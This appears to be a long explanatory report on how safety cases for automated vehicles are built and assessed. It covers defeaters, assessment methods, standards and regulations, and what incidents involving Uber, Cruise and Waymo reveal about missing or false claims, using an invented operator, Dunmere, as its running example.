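As a rough calculation, suppose there are 1,000 types of rare event, each of which happens once per 100 million miles on average. The recordings would miss about 37% of them (e⁻¹), and the road tests about 90% (e⁻⁰·¹). If the two sets of miles are independent, about 333 types would appear in neither. The deployed fleet would meet one of those about every 300,000 miles, and simulating another 10 billion miles from the same recordings would not change that rate.

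Engineering rigour depends less on the recordings. A code review can find a software fault that no recorded event would have triggered. But rigour alone cannot show how often the cars will crash, so it could not replace validation if the simulations were wrong.

Feedback from deployed vehicles is also independent of the recordings, because it comes from new events on the road. It is available only after deployment, so it cannot support the safety claim on the first day. It works best for errors that cause many near misses before anyone gets hurt, and it cannot prevent a death that is the first sign of an error.

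Safety culture affects the other three legs of the argument. Managers under pressure to launch might accept a convenient simulation result, cut short a code review and ignore reports of near misses. Koopman and Wagner call a robust culture essential, and warn developers not to set low initial standards on the promise that updates will fix the bugs. Culture is therefore more like the shared scenario catalogue than an extra leg, because if it fails, the other three may fail with it.

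Positive Trust Balance consists mostly of complementary parts, so its robustness comes more from finding errors quickly and correcting them than from having other evidence ready when one part fails.

### Completeness against robustness

Developers who want a complete argument tend to divide claims finely, so that each item on the list has its own claim. Each added sub-claim could also be false, which lowers the calculated probability that all of them are true.

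Some of that drop is an illusion. Dividing a broad claim into five narrow claims that together mean exactly the same thing cannot make the cars more dangerous or the broad claim less likely to be true. Engineers who gave the broad claim 99% and then give each of the five 99% have contradicted themselves, and should work out which figure is wrong. But each division also requires a new side-claim that the parts are enough, and that side-claim could be wrong too.

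Dividing the claims finely also makes errors easier to contain. If Dunmere has separate claims for different conditions and the one about rainy nights proves false, it can stop the service on rainy nights and keep the rest of the argument. If it has only one claim about all weather, it may have to withdraw the cars altogether until it knows more.

Overlapping legs make the top claim harder to defeat, but they also make it harder to tell which hazards each leg covers. Dunmere's simulation leg follows the hazard log, while its driving record counts injury crashes of every kind. If a hazard in the log occurs once per million kilometres, a record of 10 million kilometres would contain about ten encounters with it. If none of them led to a crash, Dunmere could be 95% confident only that the crash risk per encounter was below 26%. The record supports the claim about the fleet's overall crash rate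 but provides almost no evidence about this hazard. With several such legs, each team may assume that another has covered the hazard.

One solution is to use the legs to support different claims. The simulation leg would address every hazard in the log, and the driving record would support the top claim as a whole. If the simulator then proved faulty, the top claim would still have adequate support by Dunmere's own criterion, but the claims about the 70 behavioural hazards would lose their support. The argument would survive the error but be incomplete, and Dunmere's managers would have to decide whether to keep the cars on the road while the engineers rebuilt it.

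## How authors and assessors look for gaps and flaws

The people who write a safety case usually expect the system to be safe, and they often have a launch date to meet. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias for this reason. Hawkins summarises her related criticisms that companies often write the case after finishing the design, when it can no longer influence the system, and that some treat it as paperwork.

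A very long safety case can still omit the most important hazard. The Nimrod safety case missed the key dangers, and in his review Charles Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and virtually worthless as a safety tool. Hawkins adds that authors often include information "just in case", which makes the argument about risk harder to follow.

One accident does not show how often this happens. There is little empirical evidence about the benefits of safety cases in general, and most proposed remedies for confirmation bias are presented with a worked example but no trial. Chen and colleagues note that diagramming the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) can help people spot gaps but offers little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough.

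### Three defeaters for one claim

Reviewers can search an argument for defeaters, which are reasons why part of it might fail. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to the search for hazards, in which engineers look for ways the system could cause harm.

Dunmere's claim C3 is that the car still comes to a safe stop after any of the 30 hardware faults in the log. The evidence is that the car stopped safely in all 300 trials, ten for each fault.

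A maintenance record showing that a car lost power to its steering and stopped on a tram crossing would be a rebutting defeater. If the record is accurate and the software has not changed since, C3 is false regardless of the trial results.

An undercutting defeater would challenge the engineers' reasoning that 300 successes in 300 trials put the chance of an unsafe stop below 1%, with 95% confidence. The figure is correct for the 30 faults taken together, if they are equally common. But C3 is about every fault, and ten successful trials of one fault only put its chance of an unsafe stop below 26% at the same confidence level, so the test results, though correct, do not support C3.

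The trials would have an undermining defeater if the engineers had triggered each fault by sending an error message to the car's diagnostic system. A real sensor can fail without any error message, so the trials may show only how the car responds to faults it has already diagnosed.

Each defeater needs a different answer. Dunmere must change the car to deal with the tram crossing, or show that it has already fixed the problem. To show that the chance of an unsafe stop is below 1% for every fault, it would need 299 successful trials of each fault, or 8,970 in all, unless it settled for a weaker claim. It would have to damage or disconnect real components to answer the doubt about error messages, because more trials of the old kind would not help.

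The labels vary between authors. Hawkins uses only "rebuttal" and "undercutting", and Bloomfield and Rushby count insufficient evidence as a form of undercutting.

Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend asking how well the evidence would support the opposite claim. Dunmere's evidence for C1, the claim that the hazard log is complete, is that two separate teams produced matching lists. Suppose a reviewer starts out 50% confident in C1 and expects the lists to match 95% of the time if the log is complete. If the teams had used different sources, their lists might match only 20% of the time when a hazard was missing. The match would then raise the reviewer's confidence to

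0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83%.

But both teams started from the same crash records and the same list of the car's functions. Their lists might match 80% of the time even with a hazard missing, and in that case confidence rises only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

The evidence looks the same in both calculations. To see how weak it is, the reviewer has to ask what the teams would have found if C1 were false.

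### Eliminative argumentation

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed eliminative argumentation, a method based on defeaters, at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists the method's five components: claims, evidence, inference rules, defeaters and argument terminators. Authors state a claim, write down the reasons to doubt it, and try to eliminate each one. Their confidence in the claim grows as they eliminate doubts.

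The evidence and reasoning that eliminate a doubt can also have defeaters. If Dunmere disconnects real sensors to answer the doubt about error messages, a reviewer might reply that a disconnected sensor sends nothing, whereas a failing one may send plausible but wrong readings. Terminators mark where a branch of the argument stops. For example, the terminator "Is OK" marks an inference rule whose premise is deductively equivalent to its conclusion, so the rule cannot have an undercutting defeater.

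Barrett and colleagues explain that under Assurance 2.0 a safety case is not complete until its authors have either dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. But authors cannot dismiss a defeater they have not thought of, so the list of defeaters has the same weakness as the hazard log. A developer can also improve its score by shortening the list. If it has dismissed 18 of 20 defeaters, it could delete the remaining two and report 18 out of 18.

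Reviewers can use prompts to look for more defeaters, which are reasons a safety argument might fail. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) derives categories of defeater from publicly available safety cases. It leaves user studies to future work, so it does not establish whether using the categories helps reviewers find more problems.

Two reviewers who work separately can also estimate how many defeaters they have both missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If one reviewer finds n₁ defeaters, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

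N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose one of Dunmere's reviewers finds 24 defeaters and the other finds 20, with 16 in common. The second reviewer has found two thirds of the first reviewer's defeaters, so the second reviewer's 20 are probably about two thirds of the total, which gives N = 30. Together they have found 28, so about two are still missing.

This assumes that the reviewers search independently and that every defeater is equally easy to find. If both use the same checklist, they might have 19 defeaters in common instead of 16. The estimate would then be 25.3, and since they would have found 25 between them, their list would look almost complete. Defeaters that both reviewers struggle to spot, like the police officer at the dark junction, also make the estimate too low.

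Authors can also pad a list with doubts that are easy to answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such superficial, "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes that authors record details about each defeater, including why they included or dismissed it, what they assumed, and its potential impact. If Dunmere recorded that it dismissed the doubt about wrong sensor readings because its supplier had never seen any, a reviewer could check the supplier's records. The engineers would also know to reopen the question if they changed supplier.

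### Hawkins's six-stage method

Hawkins thinks existing notations are good enough and that developers need a better process. Reviewers usually look for flaws after the authors have finished the safety case. By then the authors have spent months arguing that the system is safe, and the design is hard to change. Hawkins wants the authors to challenge their own argument each time they add a level to it.

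In stage 1, the safety case's authors write one level of the risk argument. They look for significant challenges to it in stage 2, decide how to respond to each in stage 3, and carry out those responses in stage 4. They then return to stage 1 for the next level down. In stage 5, which can follow any of these cycles, people who did not help write the case review it. Stage 6 is monitoring and updating the case for the rest of the system's life.

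Hawkins allows five responses to a challenge: rebut it, change the system or the argument, add an argument for confidence in the disputed element, add an argument about operation, or require monitoring. He applies them to an insulin pump whose hazard log initially lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | Argue for confidence in how engineers wrote, checked and managed the document |
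| Users may modify the pump | Rebut the challenge with tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof |
| Hospital staff may use the pump in unplanned ways | Argue from training, manuals and audits of its use |
| The hazard log may be incomplete | Argue for confidence in the hazard analysis, and set up reporting of new hazards |
| Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which are not in the log | Add the hazard to the log and a claim to the argument |

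The allergic reactions show that the method can find a gap in completeness before anyone uses the pump, but they are also evidence about the analysis that produced the log. Hawkins bases confidence in the log on five conditions: the process was rigorous, clearly defined, carried out by experienced people, followed correctly and reviewed by others. If that process missed a hazard already known from earlier pumps, its authors should explain why it would not have missed others. Dunmere's two teams might well have met all five conditions, yet neither listed hand signals.

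In another example from Hawkins, a critic doubts that structured brainstorming is a good way to identify threats. The author replies that standards recommend it. That shows that the method is accepted practice, but not that it found every threat in this system.

Hawkins advises authors to record the challenges they have answered, so readers can see that somebody considered them. Because the record would soon clutter the main diagram, he suggests putting it in a separate view that readers can switch on. He also tells authors to ignore trivial challenges, which keeps the work manageable but relies on them to recognize which ones are trivial.

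The method is less specific about robustness. When new evidence contradicts part of a safety case, the team must work out which other parts depend on it. If the team concludes that the argument is still robust enough, it should document its reasons and have them reviewed. Hawkins treats the procedure for making that judgement as outside the method's scope. While the team decides, operators may have to restrict the system or stop using it. The pump is a deliberately simple example, and Hawkins leaves trials on more complex systems, and trials by independent safety case developers, to future work.

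### Waymo's argument table

Dunmere could present an argument beneath C2, its claim about driving behaviour, in the table format that Favarò and colleagues describe. The table has columns for limitations and counter-arguments.

| Column | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Context | 200 cars in one city, including driving in rain |
| Argument | The simulator reproduces braking on wet roads |
| Evidence | Comparison with 40 stops on a wet test track |
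| Limitations | The track has new asphalt and no tram rails or painted markings |
| Counter-argument | Testing every scenario on the track would avoid the simulator, but would take years |

The entry under limitations would help a reviewer because it suggests where the simulator might overstate tyre grip. The last entry is less useful because a good reason for preferring a simulator doesn't show that its results are accurate. An author could also compare the simulator with an alternative that is easy to reject.

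Leveson argues that GSN's tree of separate claims can itself encourage confirmation bias, and Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that their own format may do the same. They therefore also rely on people to counter it. The people who write Waymo's case do not own the methods they describe, which makes it easier for them to see counter-arguments. The methods' owners and other experts then correct the text, and a further reviewer looks for bias. All these reviewers work for Waymo, so they are independent of the writers but not of the company.

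The table also divides the case into rows, so if 70 of Dunmere's rows relied on the simulator, the same limitation might appear 70 times. No column would show how much of the argument would fail if that limitation proved serious.

### Scoring claims and evidence

When a safety case has hundreds of claims, assessors also need a consistent way to judge them. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) provides scoring tables as a first step towards Waymo's full Case Credibility Assessment. For each claim, assessors score two kinds of support. Procedural support means the developer has specified a process, and implementation support means the developer can show that people follow it. Assessors also score the status of each piece of evidence, independently of the claims that cite it.

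Suppose Dunmere claims that remote staff respond to every stranded car within 30 seconds. Procedural support would be a written procedure that specifies who responds and what happens when everyone is busy. Implementation support might be call records showing that staff met the limit on a Saturday night. A check of the evidence might show that the records are a draft, or that they predate the current software.

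Scoring the two kinds of support separately keeps a strength in one from hiding a weakness in the other. A company could have an excellent manual that nobody follows, or skilled staff who always respond in time but have no written procedure, so their performance might collapse if a few of them left.

This approach is good at finding weak support for the claims in a safety case. It is much less likely to find a missing claim, because there is nothing to score. Favarò and colleagues address missing claims in another part of Waymo's scheme, where they assess whether the acceptance criteria together satisfy the top goal.

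The scores also do not measure robustness directly. Schnelle and colleagues assess claims individually and in aggregate, but 70 well-supported claims could still rely on the same simulator. An assessor who also recorded how many claims cited each piece of evidence would quickly notice this. The results are mainly meant to help the company decide what to improve, so a high score does not certify safety.

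### The TÜV SÜD audit of Waymo

AVSC, an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, published guidance on assessing whether evidence supports the claims in a safety case (AVSC, 2025). The guidance gives principles, criteria and examples to help assessors identify gaps and evaluate uncertainties. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, then used this guidance and ISO 15026-2, the general standard on assurance cases, to audit Waymo.

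According to Waymo, the auditors reviewed its policies for everything from writing claims and finding evidence to managing the finished case. They also interviewed staff several times to check that people apply the policies consistently. A related audit covered remote assistance, in which staff give a car extra information about an unusual situation. The auditors assessed training and working practices and spent several days on site. Waymo reports that its safety case programme followed all of AVSC's guidance and satisfied ISO 15026-2, and that its remote assistance followed a separate AVSC best practice.

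TÜV SÜD's external audit improves on internal review because TÜV SÜD did not write the policies. But it audited the programme that produces and assesses the safety case, rather than the safety case itself. Waymo's summary does not report that the auditors searched for unlisted hazards, recalculated crash risks or tested whether the top claim would still hold without one of the methods. A company with a sound process for writing claims could still miss a hazard like the one in the police officer example.

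### Tracing a case to a reference

*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) proposes a three-stage assessment that can find some of the claims that scoring would miss. Reviewers trace the argument to safety cases that experts have already reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case, and also conduct a structured evaluation of the evidence. Wagner has applied the method to safety cases from several developers and recommends repeating it throughout development so that developers learn of gaps early.

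If the reference contains a claim about towing a disabled car and Dunmere's case does not, the assessor can ask why. Dunmere must then add the claim or explain why its case doesn't need it. Someone who has not worked on the case can do this comparison fairly quickly, without inventing every question.

However, the assessor may overlook any gap that the reference shares. The version that Wagner and Carlan published, for example, leaves out security. If every developer used the same reference, they could all have the same gaps, like Dunmere's two teams, which shared crash records. Wagner also helped to write the reference, so it would be useful to check a case against somebody else's template as well.

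The next table shows how these approaches would probably perform on four flaws in Dunmere's safety case.

| Flaw | Scoring each claim | Tracing to a reference case | Searching for defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loose horse is in the hazard log but has no claim | Unlikely to find it | Finds it if the assessor checks that every logged hazard has a claim | Finds it if a reviewer compares the log with the claims |
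| Hand signals are missing from the log | Unlikely to find it | Finds it only if the reference covers traffic officers | Finds it only if a reviewer thinks of it |
| Staff ignore the remote assistance procedure | Likely to find it | May find it when evaluating the evidence | May find it |
| One simulator supports all 70 claims about driving behaviour | May find it if assessors compare evidence across claims | Unlikely to find it from the argument alone | Likely to find it if a reviewer asks what would follow from a simulator error |

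None of these methods can reliably find the missing hand signals, because that takes knowledge of the city rather than of the documents. Dunmere might do better to show the log to a traffic officer, who could see at once that it omits hand signals.

### Language models as reviewers

Manual review is slow. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an air traffic control safety case that may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers usually know less about a system than its developers do. Some spend so long finding the argument in the text that they comment on its presentation instead of its content.

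The GSN standard recommends a four-stage review that Tim Kelly, a safety researcher, proposed in 2007. Reviewers first make sure they understand the argument. Next they check that the notation is correct, and then that the argument is stated fully enough to be judged. Finally, they criticise the argument and try to defeat it. Software can check the notation against fixed rules, but the last stage requires an understanding of the system and its environment.

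Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could help reviewers. They rewrote established review criteria as formal rules that also covered the problems a reviewer might find and possible fixes. They turned these rules into prompts and asked four models to review safety cases and similar arguments from healthcare, automotive engineering and computing. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and sorted the models' strengths and errors into topics.

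| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Best overall |
| GPT-4.1 | Second |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Behind the other two |

Most of the models reviewed the arguments relatively well, detecting and describing some real problems. But they sometimes invented things, and some of their comments were too general to help the authors much. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers still have to refine the results. All four models are now well behind the best available, so the ranking is weak evidence of what a current model could do.

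The choice of measures matters more than the ranking, because a review can be coherent and informative yet miss the most dangerous gap in the case. To measure detection, a researcher could introduce 20 known flaws into a sound safety case, then count the flaws a model finds and the false alarms it raises. The flaws should include claims deleted from the case and hazards deleted from the hazard log. A model could find the deleted claims by comparing documents, but finding a deleted hazard would require some knowledge of roads.

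Models could also make reviewers less independent. If Dunmere's authors used a model to look for defeaters and its assessor later used the same model, the assessor would probably get a similar list, so the agreement would be weak evidence that the list was complete.

### What standards and regulators require

Standards and regulations specify how to assess completeness in more detail than how to assess robustness. UL 4600, now in its third edition (2023), requires a self-audit by the developer and an independent assessment. Assessors can use its prompts to look for missing topics, and according to Favarò and colleagues, several parts of the standard suggest stating the limitations of an argument. But UL 4600 does not prescribe how to structure the argument, so developers do not have to support a claim with two independent lines of argument. An assessor who thinks that a case depends too heavily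 on one simulator has to base the objection on the general requirement that the case be compelling and valid.

ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification that guides developers through the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems that can drive without constant human supervision. It was still a draft when Waymo published its approach in 2023, and ISO published it in 2025. Assessors can use it to judge whether a developer has left out important work, but it doesn't set a minimum strength for the safety argument.

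European Union Regulation 2022/1426 has provided for type approval of fully automated vehicles since 2022. Approval authorities, or technical services acting for them, assess the manufacturer's safety concept, audit its safety management system and test the vehicle. The regulation includes a minimum set of traffic scenarios, which serves as a partial coverage specification. Its principles for assessing the credibility of simulation tools would help an assessor find the error in Dunmere's simulator, but finding the error would not show that the top claim could hold despite it.

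A United Nations working party agreed on a draft global regulation for automated driving in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, for a vote that June. The draft requires manufacturers to present a safety case, and it combines assessment of that case with tests, in-service monitoring and an audit of the safety management system. An authority that follows all these steps has several chances to find a hazard missing from the safety case, including some after the cars are on the road.

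Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves much of the detail of assessment to later rules, and the government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Until the government settles those rules, a developer like Dunmere would know how safely its cars must drive in Britain, but not exactly how an assessor would test its argument for gaps or for dependence on a single source of evidence.

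## What road incidents show about missing and false claims

A road incident can expose a weakness that every reviewer of the safety argument missed. To classify the weakness, engineers can ask whether the coverage specification included that kind of event, whether the claims about it were true, and whether the evidence for them was strong enough. They can also ask whether another safeguard prevented harm.

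| Class | What the incident reveals | Invented example at Dunmere | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing item | No claim addressed this kind of event | A police officer directs traffic, and the hazard log has no entry for hand signals | Add the item and a claim, and find out why the list lacked it |
| False claim | The argument addressed the event, but a sub-claim or side-claim was false | A car stops on a tram crossing after a steering fault | Change the car, the ODD or the claim |
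| Weak evidence | The claim may be true, but its evidence could not establish it | The simulator overstates tyre grip, though the cars still stop in time | Collect better evidence |
| Absorbed failure | Part of the argument failed, but another safeguard in it prevented harm | The camera misses a van and the lidar triggers the brakes | Repair the failed part and check how reliable the safeguard is |

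An incident can belong to more than one class, since an absorbed failure may result from a false claim or a missing item. A failure that is harmless only by luck doesn't count as absorbed, as when a Dunmere car runs a red light at an empty junction and no safeguard acts.

Few developers publish their safety cases, so outsiders have to use reports of what the car did to infer whether a claim was missing or false. Waymo has published its methods and its twelve criteria, but not its safety argument. In an American recall, the manufacturer writes the defect report, so the stated cause is the company's own account.

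### Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement. Its design did not allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

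That is one of the clearest missing items in the public record. The test programme was also not robust against the omission, because Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. This left the human operator as the main safeguard, and the operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. When Uber resumed testing that December, it kept the Volvo's braking active and put two operators in each car.

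The Cruise crash is harder to classify as a case of a missing claim or a false one. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The car stopped, then pulled over because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and in November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

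The safety argument may have omitted the case of a person trapped under the car, or it may have falsely claimed that the software could tell one kind of collision from another. In either case, the harm came from pulling over, a safety measure that normally keeps a damaged car out of traffic. Dunmere's claim C3, that a car comes to a safe stop after a hardware fault, has a similar weakness because it does not cover what the car does after stopping.

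### Waymo and school buses

Texas drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's software already had features to keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved.

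School buses were evidently on Waymo's list, since the cars had stopped for them. The problem was more likely a false claim, which may well have been true until a change elsewhere in the software. "Do not hold up priority vehicles" and "stay stopped for a school bus" are both reasonable requirements, and a car might pass separate tests of each. An argument that relies on both also needs a side-claim about which one prevails when they conflict. Waymo's remedy settled this by no longer letting the first requirement override the second.

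Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company updated the cars between 5 and 17 November. By then NHTSA had opened an investigation after media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, had also asked Waymo about a letter that listed 19 incidents. She noted its request that the cars stay off the road when children commonly get on and off buses. This restriction would have narrowed the ODD but left the rest of the safety argument unchanged.

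Waymo reported that no collisions had resulted and that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. If so, the cars had a second safeguard, but the filing does not show whether it was ever needed. Nineteen passes without a collision are weak evidence that it would have worked. Even if the passes were independent and equally risky, the chance of a collision on each could have been as high as 15% (the 95% upper bound).

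NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on another incident, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the update. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car passed while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

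This time the false claim was about operations. The car had stopped correctly, but one wrong answer from the remote assistant was enough to let it drive on, so the assistant was not an independent safeguard. A second safeguard would have kept the car stopped unless its own sensors also showed that the signals were off.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the 2025 update had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo reported the update complete, according to Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. A claim that a repair has worked needs its own evidence. Until the inquiry establishes the causes, outsiders cannot tell whether the repair failed or the later incidents had other causes, such as wrong answers from remote staff.

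### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes repeatedly in 2026, despite two rounds of repairs.

| Date | Events | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software |
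| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more closed-lane incidents, three of them on the last day | California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide |

The first two rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It attributes the defect to software that failed to recognise construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In the second cause, as in the school bus defect, one safety requirement overrode another.

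Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June and started to resume freeway driving on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available.

Waymo had already recalled its fleet over this hazard before the autumn incidents, so a missing item cannot explain them. The claim that the repaired cars would stay out of closed lanes was false, and any evidence for it was too weak. As with Dunmere's fault trials, showing a failure rate below 1% would take 299 closures without a failure, so a month without failures is weak evidence unless someone has counted the closures.

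Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that, by Waymo's account, the eleven incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The three cars on 9 November drove into a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to try to get past police who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesperson calls the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction lasts until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action.

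California's order applied only in that state, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that this was the second halt to freeway rides in California that year.

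Waymo then filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The freeway recall had no permanent remedy by the end of November. The other concerned manual traffic control, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. Some cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had corrected before it filed. This is a real case similar to that of Dunmere's officer at the dark junction. The Waymo cars failed to *stay* stopped, so their software had probably responded to the signals at first, which suggests a false claim more than a missing item.

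Waymo narrowed the ODD both times as an interim remedy for the freeway problem. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) records the first of these restrictions in June. Another recall that year concerned cars that slowed and then drove into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a fix.

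If a developer keeps its cars off freeways, its safety argument no longer depends on a false claim about freeways, but it does depend on the cars actually staying off them. That is fairly easy to support because freeways are on the map. It is harder to support the same claim about floods, because the company has to know where the water is.

### A good average and a gap in coverage

These failures happened in a fleet with a very good crash record. In November 2026, Fortune reported an analysis in which Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that Waymo cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians when it announced the school bus recall.

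The crash record is evidence about the fleet's average injury rate on the roads where it has driven. A claim about that average can be true even if a narrower claim is false, such as that a car stays stopped for a school bus or keeps out of closed lanes. The incidents are evidence about these narrower claims.

One reason is that the statistic counts injury crashes, and a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone adds none. The eleven autumn incidents could not have changed the 82% even if they had happened before the end of June.

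Rare situations also have little effect on an average. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance and automated cars have 18. If one mile in 10,000 passes a closed lane, and the automated cars start crashing on those miles at 100 times the average human rate, that adds one crash. The reduction falls only from 82% to 81%, even though the danger to road workers in the closed lanes has risen greatly.

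Comparisons with human drivers can also hide the fact that a defect in a software release can affect thousands of cars within weeks. Five people also drove past the school bus in Austin, but they made separate mistakes. An average over several years and many releases provides little information about the newest release.

The record is also more informative about injuries than about deaths. By the formula for field testing, 270 million miles is barely enough to show with 95% confidence that a fleet matches the 2016 American death rate, and only if there have been no deaths.

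A top claim of no unreasonable risk covers how risk falls on particular people as well as the average rate, and those people include construction crews who never chose to share a lane with a robotaxi. If the claim concerned only the average, there would be a good argument against stopping a fleet that prevents four in five injuries over incidents that hurt nobody. California's order fits this distinction well, because it restricted the freeways and left alone the city streets, where most of the supporting record comes from.

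### Indicators and live safety cases

Developers need a way to notice when a claim in the safety case stops being true. One way is to use a safety performance indicator (SPI), a metric with a threshold that, when crossed, signals that a claim may be false. Wagner and Carlan distinguish SPIs from evidence, though both may use the same kind of data. Developers generally collect evidence before an assessment to support a claim, but they keep measuring SPIs after deployment to check for signs that the claim is wrong.

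Lagging SPIs, such as crashes, near hits and traffic violations, measure the risk directly and belong with claims near the top of the argument, but they can be slow to give a warning. Dunmere's 200 cars drive 900,000 km in 30 days. If their injury crash rate rose to two per million kilometres, twice the limit, there would still be a 17% chance of no injury crashes in that time.

Leading SPIs, such as sensor faults and perception failure rates, belong with claims deeper in the argument. Developers can measure them in simulation and road testing as well as in service. For the school bus problem, a leading SPI might have counted how often a car waiting for a bus concluded that it was in the way. That number could have jumped in tests of the August release before any car on the road passed a bus. But a leading SPI is useful only if it predicts real harm, so Wagner and Carlan want developers to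 keep comparing predictions with what happens.

At launch, every SPI should be within its threshold, but this gives low confidence because the vehicles have driven so little. Positive Trust Balance allows this uncertainty as long as the vehicles are closely monitored. If an SPI later shows that a claim is false, Wagner and Carlan expect the developer to respond, if necessary by grounding the fleet while engineers find the cause.

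They call a safety case "live" when it links to the latest test results and fleet data and software can check some of its claims automatically. A live safety case also needs change impact analysis, which traces a change in the system or its evidence to the claims that may no longer hold. For example, if Dunmere replaced its prediction software, the analysis should flag every claim whose tests used the old version.

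The analysis can follow only recorded links. At Waymo, a change in prediction affected behaviour at school buses through a rule about priority vehicles. An engineer who had linked the school bus claim only to bus detection would have received no warning.

### The argument life cycle

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, propose three phases for developing the argument together with the system instead of writing it afterwards.

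- In baselining, engineers prepare a general template for the argument.
- In evolution, they fit it to a particular system by filling in placeholders, removing irrelevant parts and adding missing ones.
- In continuous maintenance, which begins with deployment, they monitor the argument's assumptions and revise it when necessary.

After an SPI violation, engineers investigate and may only need to recalibrate an assumption or a threshold. If the problem is deeper, they change the structure of the argument, which takes them back to the evolution phase. New laws, new standards and incidents can also prompt revisions. Loba and colleagues insist that the argument must never be invalid while the vehicles are in service, so a developer may have to restrict the vehicles before the revision is ready.

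The example is an automated truck that drives on motorways between logistics centres but not in heavy snow. The template includes the claims that the truck correctly assesses its conditions and notices when it has left its ODD, but not the claim that it then brings itself to a safe stop. The engineers add that claim for the truck, and they should also correct the template so that later projects don't start with the same gap.

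### From a crossed threshold to a revised claim

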